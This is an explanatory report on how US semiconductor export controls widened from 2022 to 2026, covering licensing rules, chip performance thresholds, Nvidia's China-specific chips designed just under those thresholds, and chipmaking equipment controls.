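# The successive widening of US semiconductor export controls, 2022 to 2025

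## How US export controls work and what changed from 2022 to 2026

US semiconductor export controls restrict the sale of advanced computer chips, and of the machines, software and know-how for making them, to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first broad set on 7 October 2022. Before that, it had mostly restricted sales to particular Chinese organizations. BIS has since expanded the controls several times, usually explaining that buyers or sellers had found a way around the previous version. It has also suspended or dropped some of the additions. The policy is a form of technology denial, which aims to keep a rival from obtaining or making a technology, rather than to punish the rival or regulate how it uses what it has.

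### From classification to license

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern exports of civilian goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items that also have military uses. Most exports need no license. To find out whether a shipment needs one, an exporter first looks up the item on the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and the reasons for controlling it. The exporter then checks whether those reasons trigger a license requirement for the destination. In its October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) created ECCN 3A090 for high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers and circuit assemblies containing them. For both codes, the main reason for control was "regional stability", which at first triggered a license requirement only for China.

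An export can also require a license because of who the customer is. The Entity List names foreign organizations to which exports need a license, which BIS usually refuses. A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on the list. The intended use can also matter. Since 2022, exporters have needed a license for certain items bound for a supercomputer in China, whoever owns it. The 2022 rule also requires American citizens and companies to get a license to support the production of the most advanced chips in China, even when they cannot tell what the chips are for.

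Exporters can apply for permission to ship items that require a license. *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, describes the process. BIS reviews each application with the Defense, Energy and State departments, and has 90 days to decide or refer the matter to the President. If the departments disagree, the case goes through a series of successively higher committees. The review policy written into the regulation determines the outcome of most cases in advance. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse a license unless the applicant provides enough evidence to persuade them otherwise. BIS applied that presumption to most applications under the 2022 rule, but promised case-by-case review for chipmaking items going to plants in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries. An exporter could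 therefore get a license to send an etching machine to a Korean-owned factory in China but not to send the same machine to a Chinese-owned one.

License exceptions let an exporter ship without an individual license if the transaction meets set conditions. One exception, created in 2023 for certain chips, requires the company to notify BIS of the planned export. BIS then has up to 25 days to say whether the company must apply for a license.

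BIS sorts countries into groups so that its rules don't have to name each one. Country Group D holds the countries of concern. D:1 covers national security concerns, D:4 missile technology and D:5 arms embargoes; China is in D:5. BIS can extend a chip rule from China to dozens of other places just by changing which groups the rule cites.

### Goods made outside the United States

These controls would have little force if they applied only to goods leaving the United States, because factories in Asia make most advanced chips. Two rules extend US jurisdiction to products made abroad. One is the de minimis rule, under which a foreign-made product falls under the EAR if controlled US content exceeds a set share of its value, normally 25 percent, or 10 percent for a few heavily sanctioned destinations. BIS can lower that threshold to zero for particular goods, so that any controlled US content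 brings them under the EAR, as it did for some advanced lithography machines in October 2023.

The foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with specified US technology or software, or in a plant where a major piece of equipment is itself the product of US technology. A processor with no American parts can still fall under the rule if, for example, a factory in Taiwan etched it with a machine from California. In 2022 BIS created two new versions of the rule, for advanced computing and for supercomputers, and extended an older one to cover more foreign-made goods going to 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List.

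### Rules that take effect before comment

A US agency normally publishes a proposed rule, collects public comments, and only then issues a final text. BIS issued the main chip rules as interim final rules, which bind exporters before the public has commented. Parts of the October 2022 rule took effect on the day of its release and the rest within two weeks, while comments stayed open until 12 December. BIS told GAO that it did this partly to avoid stockpiling. Buyers who see a proposed ban have months to stock up before it takes effect. The method worked only partly. *Where the Chips Fall*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports evidence of significant stockpiling in China under the 2022 controls. A surprise rule cannot stop buyers from stockpiling goods that are still legal but that they expect the next rule to restrict.

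Objections to one round of controls influence the next. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered revisions from the start, asking the public in the text of the 2022 rule whether "a broader or different scope of control" was warranted for the chips it had just restricted. BIS answered some of the comments on that rule in its two rules of October 2023, and some of the comments on those in April 2024. When companies complained that the rules were unclear, BIS refined definitions.

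BIS can act even faster by sending a single company an "is-informed" letter saying that a given product, customer or use now needs a license. The letter binds the company immediately, and BIS does not have to publish it. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors, received this kind of notice in April 2025 about the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can loosen controls just as quickly. On 30 September 2025 it published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on listed companies to companies at least 50 percent owned by them. It suspended the rule six weeks later. In *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), BIS prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027 and noted that the law did not require it to seek comment first. The rulemaking procedure therefore does not make controls harder to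 relax than to tighten.

### Why chips, and how large a lead

Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialized processors, and very few companies make those processors or the tools used to produce them. GAO notes that some steps and critical materials in advanced chipmaking depend on a limited number of suppliers, including ones in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. American firms are strong in chip design, design software and several kinds of factory equipment. A government that controls one of these chokepoints, or can persuade the allies who do, can cut off a buyer that has no other supplier. CSIS describes the October 2022 controls as working backward along this supply chain, from chips to the software and machines used to produce them, and then to the components of those machines.

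BIS justified the first round of controls by saying that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. BIS did not try to separate military buyers from civilian ones. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" joins civilian research and industry to the defense sector. BIS argued that this made it harder to tell which items served a restricted purpose and weakened existing controls, so even the first round was partly a repair to an older rule.

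Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had announced a broader aim three weeks earlier, at a technology summit on 16 September (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. He argued that this was no longer enough for advanced logic and memory chips, and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He also said that the controls the United States and its allies had placed on Russia that year had forced the Russians to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He took this as proof that export controls could harm an adversary as well as prevent a sale.

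Under a sliding scale, officials can lift controls on older products as the frontier advances, because the gap stays the same. Once the aim becomes the largest possible gap, they no longer have that reason to lift controls, and they have a reason to act against every route by which the rival can still catch up.

On 12 October, five days after BIS released the rule, Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, at Georgetown University, described the policy with his better-known phrase, "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies. He said that the phrase was an old one from think tanks and conferences that the administration was now putting into practice, and that chokepoints for foundational technologies had to be inside the yard. Unlike the aim of "as large of a lead as possible", a small yard implies a limit to what the government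 will restrict. The administration never said which of the two should give way if narrow controls let too much technology through.

*Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls*, a primer posted near the end of Biden's term on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, describes a trade-off between covering everything a rule should, making it enforceable, and limiting damage to ordinary trade. A ban on selling missiles in purple crates would be easy to enforce, but buyers could avoid it by ordering green crates. On this account, "small yard, high fence" prioritized limiting damage to trade over coverage and enforceability. Narrow technical limits left products just outside them legal, and narrow limits on use left many buyers free to purchase goods and pass them on. The argument persuasively explains why workarounds appeared, but it does not show that a wider first rule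 would have held, since a wider rule gives more firms a reason to evade it.

### The rounds

These were the main rounds between October 2022 and November 2026:

| Round | What BIS added | Gap or workaround behind it | Suspension or repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips, supercomputers, chipmaking equipment and Americans' support for Chinese chipmaking | Civilian purchases that serve military programs | – |
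| October 2023 | New performance test for chips; wider equipment controls; license requirements for more than 40 further countries | Processors redesigned to fit under the limits; purchases through third countries | – |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds AI processors; more foreign-made chipmaking tools; 140 Entity List additions | Tools shipped from factories outside the United States; unlisted firms tied to Huawei | – |
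| January 2025 | Checks by contract chipmakers on their customers | Suspected front companies for Huawei | – |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing of AI chips and some AI models | Smuggling through third countries, among wider aims | BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and repealed it in November 2026 |
| April 2025 | License requirement for Nvidia's H20, by letter | Risk of diversion to Chinese supercomputers | The government agreed in July 2025 to license sales |
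| May 2025 | License requirement for chip-design software, by letter | None announced | BIS withdrew the letters in July 2025 |
| September 2025 | Affiliates Rule; more Entity List additions | Trade through unlisted subsidiaries | BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025, now until 10 January 2027 |
| November 2026 | License requirements for chips going to data centers that serve Chinese companies on a large scale, and for five more countries | Renting computing power in third countries | – |

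The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the trend since October 2022 as expansion "in fits and starts". That description suits 2025 better than the years before it. Until January 2025, new restrictions far outweighed relief, which consisted mainly of license exceptions meant to avoid disrupting supply chains and to reward countries that adopted equivalent controls. Then the Trump administration, facing protests from industry and allied governments, declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and within months it had imposed and withdrawn the restriction on design software. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added the data center control and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

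Some of the expansion of the controls had little to do with workarounds. BIS officials told GAO that they planned periodic updates to keep up with advancing technology and to make the rules clearer. A chip limit set in 2022 would have needed review by 2026 even if every company had complied with its intent.

### Workarounds and the ratchet

A workaround is any way to obtain a controlled capability that a rule fails to block in practice. Harithas and Schumacher of CSIS divide those that appeared after October 2022 into three kinds. In a technical gap, the regulator has measured the wrong thing or missed a component. In 2022 BIS relied heavily on the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, which manufacturers could easily adjust, and it gave too little attention to memory until 2024. In legal circumvention, a company changes its product or supply route to comply with the letter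 of the rule. Nvidia redesigned its processors, and equipment makers could supply Chinese plants from factories outside the United States. The third kind, illegal evasion, is not strictly a loophole because it breaks the rule. It includes smuggling and similar violations, with some bulk orders worth more than $100 million.

The sorting is useful because the remedies differ. A technical gap calls for a better measure, and a loophole calls for a broader definition or a longer jurisdictional reach. BIS also answered smuggling with wider rules, although the trade was already illegal and would seem to call for more investigators. In October 2023 it extended license requirements to more countries to prevent diversion, and in December 2024 it added eight new "red flags", warning signs that require a seller to examine a customer more closely. These changes placed new duties on lawful traders in third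 countries.

The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. CSIS classifies purchases through Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries as illegal evasion, but it also says that the 2022 controls were aimed mainly at entities inside China, which would have left many such purchases lawful. Rented computing power is even harder to classify, because it required neither redesigning a product nor hiding a shipment. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces its legality to a 2009 opinion in which BIS held that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. When BIS changed course in November 2026, it spoke in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) of making sure that foreign data centers could not be used to circumvent existing restrictions,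 although its own earlier reading of the law may have allowed the conduct it was calling circumvention.

If this cycle of rules and workarounds repeats often enough, it could become a ratchet, in which governments tighten controls more easily than they loosen them, so coverage grows and does not shrink back. The rounds up to January 2025 look much like a ratchet, but the reversals of 2025 do not. Whether technology denial inherently leads to wider controls is disputed. Any restriction narrow enough to spare ordinary trade may invite workarounds until the regulator broadens it. Or the controls may have grown because of choices that could have been made differently, such as a poorly chosen chip parameter in 2022 or a goal with no stopping point.

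## Chip performance thresholds and the processors redesigned to fit under them

In 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose two parameters for controlling chips, and one of them, the speed at which a processor exchanges data with other processors, was a poor choice. As first written, ECCN 3A090 required a license for China if a chip could transfer 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions over all its connections, and also scored 4,800 or more for computing power. A chip that fell below either threshold was not covered, however far it exceeded the other.

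The score multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), by the number of bits in each operation. AI processors can usually process shorter numbers proportionally faster, so speed alone would depend on which format the manufacturer reported. BIS gave the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Either way, the score is 4,800. If a chip scored differently in different formats, the highest score counted. The same limit applied to analog circuits, artificial neurons and mixtures of designs.

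The transfer rate made some sense as a marker of chips meant for AI because the processors that train a large model constantly exchange partial results, and slow links leave them idle. Graphics cards for games can also compute quickly, but they have much less need for fast links. BIS also covered any chip "programmable to have" the listed rate, so a manufacturer could not avoid the controls by limiting a full-speed chip in software. The rate did not include connections to a chip's working memory, which became important later.

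### The A800 and H800

When the rule came out, Nvidia's main data center processor was the A100. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992, and its links carry 600 gigabytes per second. Its score was 4 percent over the rule's limit, and its link speed matched the limit exactly. The fit is so close that BIS probably had this chip in mind when it set the limits.

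Nvidia kept the A100's computing power, cut its link speed to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold the result in China as the A800. It then did the same with the A100's much faster successor, the H100, whose links carry 900 gigabytes per second. Most sources give the resulting H800's link speed as 400 gigabytes per second, though early news reports put it at about half the H100's, or roughly 450. Both figures are well under the limit of 600, so the difference doesn't affect the chip's legal status.

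Nvidia's A800 and H800 were under the 2022 US limits only in the speed of their links to other chips, although CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023) describes their performance as just under the limit. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, credits the H800 with the same 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second as the H100. Multiplying that figure by the bit length gives a score of 15,832, more than three times both the limit and the score of the A100, which BIS had just restricted. The 2022 rule thus allowed Nvidia to sell China a processor with far more computing power than one it banned.

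Slower links cause delays, but engineers can hide part of the delay by having chips calculate while data is in transit. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months, according to an earlier IFP analysis. The H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it.

### What BIS rewrote in October 2023

In the second version of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) wrote that it had learned of further chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it had restricted. It kept the figure of 4,800 but removed the second condition, the transfer rate, and this alone was enough to bring in the A800 and H800. The press release for the rule, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023), attributed the removal to public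 comments, recent technology and an analysis of how the first rule had affected national security.

The text of the rule is inconsistent on this point. When a commenter asked BIS how to calculate the transfer rate, BIS replied that it "retains this parameter" in the revised 3A090, but the new 3A090 contains no such parameter. A transfer rate remains only in 3A991.p, a separate entry for less powerful chips, where the figure is 150 gigabytes per second.

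Other commenters had complained that "operations" had no agreed meaning, so two engineers could give the same chip different scores. BIS worked with its technical advisory committee on a replacement, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and AI models consist largely of this calculation. The TPP formula doubles MacTOPS because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Data sheets normally include this doubling in the advertised speed, so multiplying that speed by the bit length gives a chip's TPP.

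Two details of the definition can each change a chip's score by a factor of two. The first is the speed used. Manufacturers often advertise a speed "with sparsity", which applies only when the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. TPP uses the lower speed, without such skipping, as the 2022 score did. The second is the bit length. The 2022 rule used the longest input or output of an operation, but AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results in 32 bits, so a literal reading could have doubled the A100's score to 9,984. The 2023 rule uses only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied.

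TPP is still a rough measure. IFP points out that it treats 4-bit and 8-bit calculations as comparable, although for many AI tasks they are not. Nvidia's GB300, for example, performs 15,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits and 5,000 trillion at 8 bits, so its TPP is 60,000 at 4 bits and 40,000 at 8 bits. The rule uses the higher figure. In December 2025, IFP found that AI companies were not yet using the extra 4-bit speed to train models.

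### Performance density and the two tiers

With only a limit of 4,800, a manufacturer could have divided a powerful processor into several weaker ones and sold them together. BIS explained that it wanted to prevent buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" with the same combined power. It therefore added a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

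A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. The applicable area, in square millimetres, covers every logic die made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that advanced factories use. Cutting a die into quarters divides both its TPP and its area by four, so the density stays the same.

The revised 3A090 has two tiers, which BIS labeled .a and .b:

| Paragraph | Total processing performance | Performance density |
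|---|---|---|
| .a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| .a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| .b.1 | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| .b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

A data center chip in tier .a needs a license, which BIS presumes it will refuse for China. For a data center chip in tier .b, the seller can instead use the 25-day notification procedure under the license exception Notified Advanced Computing.

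Without the transfer rate criterion, the limits could cover fast gaming cards, so BIS wrote an exemption for them. It depends on whether a chip is "designed or marketed for use in datacenters", and so partly on how its maker advertises it. If a chip is not, and its TPP is below 4,800, 3A090 does not apply. Above 4,800, the seller of such a chip can use the notification procedure.

The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 19.4. If Nvidia had split the design into four chips with a TPP of 3,958 each, all four would have been under 4,800, but their density would still have been 19.4, so .a.2 would have covered them. If it had split the design into ten, each chip would have had a TPP of 1,583, below the floor of 1,600 under which density does not matter. BIS accepted that gap. It is less useful than it looks because ten tiny chips need a great deal of wiring and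 packaging to do the work of one.

In practice, the thresholds also limit a processor made from one die to a TPP just under 2,400 if it is to stay outside both tiers, though the rule does not state this ceiling. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 falls outside .b.1 only if its density is below 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimetres of logic. Chipmaking machines can print at most about 860 square millimetres in a single exposure. A chip just under the ceiling still needs a die of almost 750 square millimetres to keep its density below 3.2.

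### The H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 296 trillion at 8 bits. Either rate gives a TPP of 2,368, which is 1.3 percent below the threshold. With the H100's die of 814 square millimetres, its performance density is 2.9.

The following table applies both versions of the test to Nvidia's chips, using die sizes and speeds from published specifications:

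| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Transfer rate (GB/s) | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.0 | 600 | Covered | Covered by .a.1 and .a.2 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Not covered: slow links | Covered by .a.1 and .a.2 |
| H100 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4 | 900 | Covered | Covered by .a.1 and .a.2 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | Not covered: slow links | Covered by .a.1 and .a.2 |
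| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9 | 900 | Not covered: TPP below 4,800 | Not covered: TPP below 2,400 and density below 3.2 |

The density measure helps explain the H20's odd design, a very large die that does little computing. Under the definition, disabled parts of a die still count towards its area. Nvidia could therefore reduce the performance of the H100's silicon and get a low density, because the area stayed the same. If the die had been 740 square millimetres or smaller, a TPP of 2,368 would have put the chip in tier .b.

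The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's computing power. But BIS had stopped counting the transfer rate, so Nvidia could give the H20 the full 900 gigabytes per second, which it had reduced for the H800. BIS had never limited memory bandwidth, the speed at which a processor reads its memory. *Analysis of Nvidia’s China‑Specific Cut‑Down GPUs*, by Architects' Tech Alliance, lists 96 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second for the H20. The H100's bandwidth is about 3.35 terabytes per second.

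That combination suits inference (running a finished model) much better than training. A language model writes its answer one token, a word or part of one, at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. With 8-bit parameters, the chip performs only two operations per request for each byte it reads, a multiplication and an addition. The H20 can perform 74 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, enough to serve 37 requests at once, while the H100 could serve almost 300. On this simplified arithmetic, both chips spend most of their time waiting for memory when they serve fewer than 37 requests at once, so the chip that reads faster also generates tokens faster. The H20 has about 19 percent more memory bandwidth, which fits IFP's statement that it is 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference.

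During training, the chip applies each parameter it reads to many tokens at once, so computing power is the bottleneck. The same is true when a model processes a long prompt before answering. The H20 is slow at both, so the claim that it beats the H100 holds only for the part of inference that generates text.

A slow chip can still be useful. The Chinese company Tencent mentioned H20s in the published code for its Hunyuan-Large model, although the instructions covered only fine-tuning, the adjustment of a model after its main training. IFP calculated that the whole training run would have taken four to nine months on 2,700 H20s and inferred, from evidence that is suggestive at best, that Tencent had probably used a larger cluster.

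IFP mainly objected that the thresholds dated from a time when inference played a small part in developing advanced models. By 2025 developers were using inference to generate training data and to let models practice on problems and learn from the results. "Reasoning" models also give better answers when they spend more computation on each one. A limit on computing power for training therefore no longer restricted everything BIS cared about.

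### Raimondo's warning

On 2 December 2023, just over six weeks after BIS released the new thresholds, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo complained at a defense conference in California that Nvidia had designed chips around the 2022 limits. She said that if a company redesigned a chip "around a particular cut line that enables them to do AI", she would control it "the very next day". Martin (2023) reports in *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* that Nvidia had already responded to the October rule by designing three new AI products for China. Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China* adds that she wanted an understanding with the industry based on the government's national security goal.

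Raimondo was asking companies to comply with the purpose of the rule, which was hard to reconcile with what BIS had written in October. Some companies had argued that their compliance programs made further controls less necessary. BIS answered that such programs "are designed to follow the rules as they are written" and could not replace regulation. Nvidia's engineers had followed the rules as written, using the formulas and thresholds that BIS had published. The rule appealed to companies mainly because they could calculate whether a chip complied.

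The threat also depended on BIS acting quickly. BIS took 16 months to restrict the H20, and Nvidia produced about a million of them in 2024 alone.

### The letter of April 2025

The US government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that the company needed a license to export the H20 to China and the other arms-embargoed countries, or to companies with headquarters or a parent company there, according to Nvidia's securities filing (Nvidia, 2025). The requirement also covered any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government said it was concerned that customers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. On 14 April it told Nvidia that the requirement would remain in place indefinitely (filing quoted in TipRanks, 2025).

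Unlike the October 2023 criteria, these do not include computing power. They restore the speed of links between chips, which BIS had dropped, and add memory bandwidth for the first time. The government used an existing product as the limit instead of setting a number. The words "or combination thereof" leave it unclear whether a chip with slower memory and faster links would meet the criteria.

The concern about supercomputers was based on a 2022 rule that requires a license for items bound for them, including many ordinary chips. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit computing power or 200 petaflops of 32-bit computing power within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second.) Just before Nvidia's disclosure, IFP argued that the H20 was heading for such systems. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16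 billion worth, or about 1.3 million chips. IFP calculated that 2,700 H20s would reach the limit, so the buyers would have had to split their chips among almost 500 separate clusters to stay within the law.

IFP's figure of 2,700 uses the H20's speed in TF32, which is "32-bit" only on a generous reading, because this Nvidia format takes up 32 bits but calculates with fewer. At the chip's ordinary 32-bit speed of 44 trillion calculations per second, a supercomputer would need about 4,500 H20s. The buyers would have had to spread their order over nearly 300 clusters, which is still implausible, since companies building AI data centers gain a lot from concentrating their chips. IFP's conclusion still holds, but it shows only that a violation was likely, because nobody had inspected the data centers.

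Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia first expected the restriction to cost it $5.5 billion, and that the new controls also covered the MI308 from its competitor AMD. In its results for the quarter, Nvidia (2025) recorded a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and for supplies it had already committed to buy. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the letter arrived, and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth. It expected to lose about $8 billion in H20 revenue the following quarter.

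Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia readies cut-down HGX H20 GPU for China* reported that Nvidia was then preparing a further downgraded H20 and had told large Chinese cloud companies about it. The US government reversed its position on the original H20 in July and later allowed licensed sales of the much more powerful H200.

### Does every line invite a product just beneath it?

Nvidia's behavior supports the claim that a numerical limit will always produce a chip that just meets it. Chinese customers wanted the best processors they could legally buy, and Nvidia wanted their business. Its engineers could see from a published threshold exactly how much performance they could offer. After each of the first two rules, they used nearly all of what it allowed, and they reportedly set out to do so again after the letter. BIS had tried to make the cutoff less abrupt in 2023 by adding a notification tier below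 the licensing tier, but the H20 fell just below the notification tier.

The usual reply is that the controls still worked because the redesigned chips were worse. IFP strongly criticizes H20 sales but agrees, arguing that Chinese companies would probably have developed powerful models much faster with full access to the best American chips. It quotes DeepSeek's chief executive saying that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, never money.

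The H800 kept all of the H100's computing power for AI, and DeepSeek's results suggest that skilled engineers could cope with its slower links between chips. The H20 had 85 percent less computing power than the H100. At IFP's price of roughly $12,000 per H20, a buyer would need about $80,000 worth of them to match a single H100's computing power, well above what an H100 sold for. The 2023 threshold made training on legal chips much more expensive, which the 2022 threshold had largely failed to do.

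Buyers can partly make up for weak chips by ordering more of them. The 1.3 million H20s ordered by Chinese buyers equal about 200,000 H100s in total computing power, or roughly one Colossus, then the largest AI cluster in the world. IFP noted that the orders amounted to more than six times the number of chips in Colossus, but that comparison overstates their computing power because Colossus ran on H100s. The orders still represented a lot of computing power for chips that complied with every published limit, although using it for training would have required far more electricity, space and networking than an equivalent H100 cluster.

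Manufacturers will almost inevitably design chips just below any threshold, but these chips defeat the control only if the test misses something important. In 2022 BIS controlled a chip only if both its computing power and the speed of its links exceeded set thresholds, so a chip with slow links escaped the control however powerful it was. BIS could have avoided this mistake, since a manufacturer can slow the links without changing the processor. The gap that allowed the H20 was harder to foresee, because inference became more important to AI developers between October 2023, when BIS set the thresholds, and 2025.

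IFP proposed two ways to close the gap. BIS could add memory bandwidth to the published thresholds, which would be easy to update but would give designers another limit to design around. Or it could restrict every data center AI chip packaged with memory that already needs a license when sold separately. Designers could avoid that rule only by using slower memory, which would remove most of what made the H20 attractive.

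Controlling individual products by letter, as the government did in April 2025, makes it harder for companies to design chips that fit just under a limit. It also shifts risk to the companies. Nvidia lost billions on a chip that had been legal when it was designed, and a company that expects such a loss may design its next chip further below the limit. But the April letter set the limit at the H20's own bandwidth, which gave companies a new threshold to design under.

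In July 2025, a letter from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) proposed that the Commerce Department set a floating limit slightly above the best chips China could make, instead of measuring chips against American technology. The limit would rise whenever Chinese chips improved. American companies would still build products that just met the limit, but this would be intended, since those products would give Chinese buyers little that they could not get at home. The approach would suit a government that wanted to keep its own exports from narrowing its lead, but it would abandon the attempt to hold China's computing power at a fixed level.

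## Chipmaking equipment and the reach over foreign suppliers

Limits on imported processors lose their effect if Chinese factories can make equivalent ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore also restricted the machines that chip factories, or fabs, use to coat silicon wafers with thin layers of material, print patterns on them and etch the patterns in. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), such machines also make chips for communications, health care and transportation, so BIS needed a way to single out the fabs it wanted to hold back.

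### Which fabs count as advanced

BIS applied the controls according to the chips a fab produces. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a CSIS report by Allen and Goldston (2025), gives the 2022 limits for an "advanced-node" chip as 16 nanometres or less for logic chips (processors), 18 nanometres or less for DRAM (working memory), and 128 or more layers for NAND (storage). The definition also covers any logic chip with non-planar transistors, whatever its maker calls the process. That addition is useful because a name like "7-nanometre" now refers to a generation of technology, not the size of any part of the chip.

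The first equipment list, ECCN 3B090, had only eleven entries, all for machines that deposit thin layers, mostly of metal, on a wafer. Sellers needed a license to send these machines anywhere in China. The list included no lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on the wafer. An older international control already covered the most advanced lithography machines, and the Dutch government had never let ASML, their only maker, ship one to China.

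BIS relied much more on an end-use control. A seller needed a license for any item subject to the EAR, however ordinary, if it knew that a Chinese fab would use the item to develop or produce advanced-node chips. The seller could ship the same item without a license to a fab that made only older chips, unless the item was on the short list or the buyer was on the Entity List. The control spared most trade, but it depended on what the seller knew about the buyer.

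The third part of the 2022 package restricted "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and companies, even when the machine involved contained nothing American. BIS has long restricted Americans from helping foreign weapons programs. In the 2022 package it judged that supporting advanced chip production could amount to such help, a judgment Allen and Goldston describe as novel. ASML responded by telling its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

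One commenter told BIS that no allied government had given its own citizens a similar warning. In October 2023, in a round that otherwise mostly added restrictions, BIS narrowed one of the broadest controls of 2022. It exempted individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or close partner countries, as long as no company from China or another arms-embargoed country holds a majority stake in them. BIS explained that the original rule had discouraged those companies from employing Americans.

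### How older machines print smaller features

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate, called a mask, and projects a reduced image onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be:

narrowest line = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure of a dense pattern. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. They hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. Their limit is therefore 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and with a numerical aperture of 0.33 their limit is about 10 nanometres.

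The finest wires in a 7-nanometre process are about 20 nanometres wide, too narrow for a single DUV exposure. A fab can still make them by multi-patterning, which splits a dense pattern into several sparser ones. In the simplest version, the machine prints every other line and then prints the missing lines in the gaps. In another, the fab prints one line, deposits a film on both sides of it and etches the original line away, leaving two thinner lines.

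Both methods require more exposures and more deposition and etching for each layer, so the fab produces fewer wafers with the same machines and has more chances to ruin each one. The separate exposures also have to line up. If the lines are 20 nanometres wide, an error of 2.4 nanometres shifts a line by 12 percent of its width. Engineers call the accuracy of this alignment "overlay", and the Dutch and American governments later used it to decide which DUV machines to control.

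### The Mate 60 Pro

On 29 August 2023, while Commerce Secretary Raimondo was visiting China, the Chinese electronics company Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had made the phone's processor with a 7-nanometre process. SMIC, which had no EUV machines, had used DUV machines and multi-patterning, as the Taiwanese company TSMC had done for its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018.

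SMIC had reached 7 nanometres before the 2022 controls, so the phone was not evidence that it had done so in spite of them. TechInsights found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022, three months before BIS issued the controls. But a mining chip is small and repetitive, while Huawei was selling a complicated processor in a mass-market product. Raimondo told Congress in September 2023 that the government had no evidence that SMIC could make 7-nanometre chips "at scale", which left open how many it was making and at what cost.

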